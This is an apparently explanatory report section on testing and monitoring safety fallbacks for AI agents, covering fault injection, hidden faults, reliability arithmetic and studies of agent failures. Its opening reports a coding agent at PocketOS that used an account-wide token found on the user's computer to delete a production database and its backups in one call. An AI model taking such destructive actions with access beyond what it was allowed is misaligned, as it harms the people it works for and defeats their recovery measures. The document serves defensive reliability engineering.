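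A software agent can damage a system and its fallback at once, as happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The company used the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the company's founder said the agent deleted the production database and its volume-level backups in a single call, which led to a 30-hour outage.

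In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the cloud provider Railway's version of the incident, explaining that the agent found an access token on the user's computer that covered the whole account. Deletions from Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, but the agent used an older interface that deleted immediately. The deletion also affected the backups, making them look unavailable. Railway later recovered the data, and it now delays deletions through that interface too. A daily check that the backups existed would have succeeded until the incident, because the same call removed both the database and the backups.

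To find shared causes, a developer can list everything the agent and the fallback both need, such as a password, a network connection, a cloud provider or a language model, and then remove each one in a test. The developer should also start the fallback from states in which the agent has failed, because tests on a healthy system would measure only the 1 in 100. The 3/n rule also applies to tests from these failed states, if they are independent.

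### Faults that stay hidden until someone tests

A fallback can break long before anyone needs it. For example, a password may expire or a backup job may stop running while the agent keeps working normally. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, explains in *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* that the chance of such a hidden fault grows until a test reveals the fault and someone repairs it.

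If hidden faults occur at a rate of λ per day and a complete test is run every T days, the fallback is out of order about λT/2 of the time, plus repair time. With one hidden fault every 200 days on average, λT/2 is 7.5% for monthly tests, 1.75% for weekly tests and 0.25% for daily tests.

A second fallback helps less if the same fault can disable both. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the formulas from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. The term for shared faults is β × λ × (T/2 + repair time), where β is the fraction of failures that are shared, λ is the failure rate and T is the time between tests. With weekly tests and immediate repairs, two independent fallbacks of this kind would both be out of order 0.04% of the time. If 10% of failures were shared, they would both be out of order 0.21% of the time, about five times as often.

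These calculations assume that each test reveals every fault. Because a test can miss some, *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) separately counts the faults that only a real emergency would expose. If the weekly test finds 90% of faults, the other 10% accumulate. After a year without a real emergency, there is about a 17% chance that at least one of these undetected faults is present.

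Checking that a backup file exists is an incomplete test, and restoring the file on a separate computer is a much better one. However, *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) notes that a full test requires real conditions and may create more hazards than it prevents. For the payment agent, a reasonable compromise would be to interrupt a one-dollar transfer between the company's own accounts.

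### Causing faults on purpose

Many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in live use, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out. Developers therefore cause them deliberately in a test environment, a method known as fault injection. The payment agent would need at least these tests:

| Fault | How to cause it | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Lost reply | Let the bank make the transfer, then discard its answer | Exactly one transfer, and the shield establishes that it happened |
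| Late monitor | Delay the monitor's decision past its deadline | The action does not run, and the fallback starts on time |
| Missing backup | Remove the latest copy or replace it with a damaged one | The shield blocks any change that relies on the backup |
| Unanswered escalation | Let nobody respond to the call for help | The system stays safe for the promised time, then uses its next fallback |
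| Lost access | Cancel the fallback's password during a task | The shield detects this before the agent starts another transfer |

The developer should also combine faults, since a network failure could delay the monitor and block the escalation together.

Tools for some of these tests already exist. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes one that can delay a model's response or make one of the agent's tools appear to be missing, without changes to the agent's main program. It also marks the affected step in the log. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses repeatable fault schedules, so that different designs can be tested under matched conditions. It separately tests wrong but plausible answers, which trigger no error message.

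An evaluator should ask how the developer knows that each fault occurred. In 500 of the original trials on each of two platforms, Xu could not confirm from the records whether a reply had been lost or delayed. Xu classified these trials as unknown and ran a new set with direct confirmation. The detector for harmful outcomes also needs to be checked, because a broken detector also reports zero failures. In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) first tested the detectors on cases already known to be harmful or harmless.

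Fault injection measures how often the fallback fails once a fault has occurred. To get an overall failure rate, the developer has to multiply that figure by how often the fault occurs in practice. If the fallback fails after 2% of lost replies, and one reply in 1,000 is lost, lost replies cause the fallback to fail in 1 of every 50,000 calls.

### Which controls reach which errors

If the bank's reply to a transfer request is lost, the agent sees the same timeout whether or not the bank made the transfer. Repeating the request may pay twice, and giving up may leave the payment unmade. Wang argues that even a better model cannot guarantee the right choice if the two situations look identical. The interface has to show whether the transfer went through or make one action safe in both cases, for example by numbering requests so that the bank can ignore a repeat of one it has already carried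 out.

Xu tested several such controls with ten kinds of fault, in 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux, and used a separate record at the target system to count what actually happened. Wang tested three language models (Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol) on six kinds of task, in paired runs that differed only in the interface.

| Error | Control | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
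| Reply lost or delayed | Request numbers that the target system checks | No repeated actions in 100 trials, against 66 in simpler designs | Xu |
| Crash after the action took effect | Asking the target system what happened | No unclear outcomes in 100 trials, against 100 without the check | Xu |
| The agent's program loses its working data | Progress saved outside the program | Recovery in all 72 pairs, against none without it | Wang |
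| Data or permissions change after the agent has planned | Checks at the moment of writing | Unsafe changes fell by 50 percentage points | Wang |
| A tool reports the wrong result | Checking the actual result | False final claims fell by 28 percentage points | Wang |

Recovery requires more than preventing repeated actions. When Xu kept the request numbers but switched off the check with the target system, no action was repeated, but the software could never determine whether an interrupted action had taken effect. A fallback needs that information to complete or reverse a transfer.

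The controls also have drawbacks. Xu's full design handled about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. It also marked an action as finished only if a record of it had been saved, so when Xu made record writes fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. A full disk could therefore disable this part of a shield.

The improvement in Wang's study averaged 28 points across models, but it was 35 points for Qwen, 48 for DeepSeek and zero for GPT, which already reported uncertain results cautiously. Wang also chose faults that each control was meant to handle, so the results do not show how often the controls would help in ordinary use.

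A larger model is not a reliable substitute for such controls. Iannillo and colleagues compared how OpenAI's gpt-oss models with 20 and 120 billion parameters handled faults in three agent frameworks. They based the mix of faults on problem reports from 1,774 public software projects. With faults, the average task score across both models fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one, and it completed 91.1% of the runs with faults, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model. The results are uncertain enough that size could still help modestly. Nearly all the faults were permanent, so the study provides little evidence about brief outages.

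Errors in long tasks can start well before they become visible. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude to analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the main dataset, the first error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only 7.

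For each run, Claude also judged which controls could have detected the error and reached the part of the system it affected. An independent reviewer who read the ignored evidence could have done both for 74% of the errors, a fixed statement of the task and its limits for 67%, a fresh check of the agent's beliefs against its surroundings for 43%, and human review for 33%. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated the error.

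These are judgements from reading logs, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. None of the agents' responses fully removed an error, but the study included only failed runs, which would usually exclude successful recoveries. Almost none of the runs changed an outside system, so the percentages may not apply to payments or deletions.

The study also found a fault in the test software. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the test software then printed a final answer that no agent had given. An evaluator should therefore check a sample of raw logs as well as the summary. The same filter might also block a fallback that uses the same provider.

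### What to record in operation

Ordinary use produces evidence slowly. If the shield uses its fallback ten times a day, 30,000 uses take more than eight years. The operator should still record each use, its result and the time it took. If the claim was based on one use per 1,000 tasks but the fallback is used once per 100, it will fail ten times as often as planned, even if it is as reliable as claimed.

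Near misses are more common than failures and can reveal a problem sooner. For a car, the operator could record the smallest difference between the clear road ahead and its stopping distance. For the shopping agent, the operator could record the smallest number of affordable pairs left in the cart, and for a database, the age of the last backup successfully restored. If these measurements worsen from month to month, the operator should act before a fallback becomes unavailable.

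The log should also include every case in which the shield found no safe action, and any disturbance beyond the stated limits. If the shield finds no safe action even once while disturbances are within those limits, the claim of "always" is false. If the claim is instead that this happens in at most 1 in 10,000 calls, the chance of two or more failures in 3,000 calls is at most 3.7%, so two failures would be a good reason to suspend the claim and investigate.

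Industrial operators already update their estimates in this way. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF's *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023) gives methods for revising failure rates and test intervals. Vatn, at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains that the original calculations have to use generic data, which may not match how new equipment performs.

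### Changes that void the evidence

A claim applies to the system that the developer tested. The following changes void at least part of the evidence:

- The agent gets a new tool or permission. It may now reach states that nobody tested, or be able to damage its own fallback.
- An outside service changes. Railway's switch from immediate to delayed deletion made recovery easier, but a provider could also make the opposite change while the agent's own software stays the same.
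- The operator changes the language model or its instructions. Failure rates measured with the old agent no longer apply, although a certificate that covers every possible agent may. Wang warns that a hosted model's behaviour can drift even when its exact identifier is on record.
- The operator runs more agents or gives them longer tasks. This can exceed the time horizon or overload the people who handle escalations.
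- Someone changes the fallback, including its passwords, backup schedule or staff.
- Outsiders gain a way to influence the agent. Failure rates from ordinary use do not predict what an attacker will do.
- The owner changes the definition of harm. Earlier tests may have counted some harmful outcomes as successes.

The developer should record which parts of the system each test depends on, so that a small change requires repeating only the tests it affects. Whenever it starts, the shield can compare the current tools, permissions and software versions with the tested ones, and keep the agent in read-only mode if they differ. It cannot detect every change to an outside service this way, so the claim also needs an expiry date.
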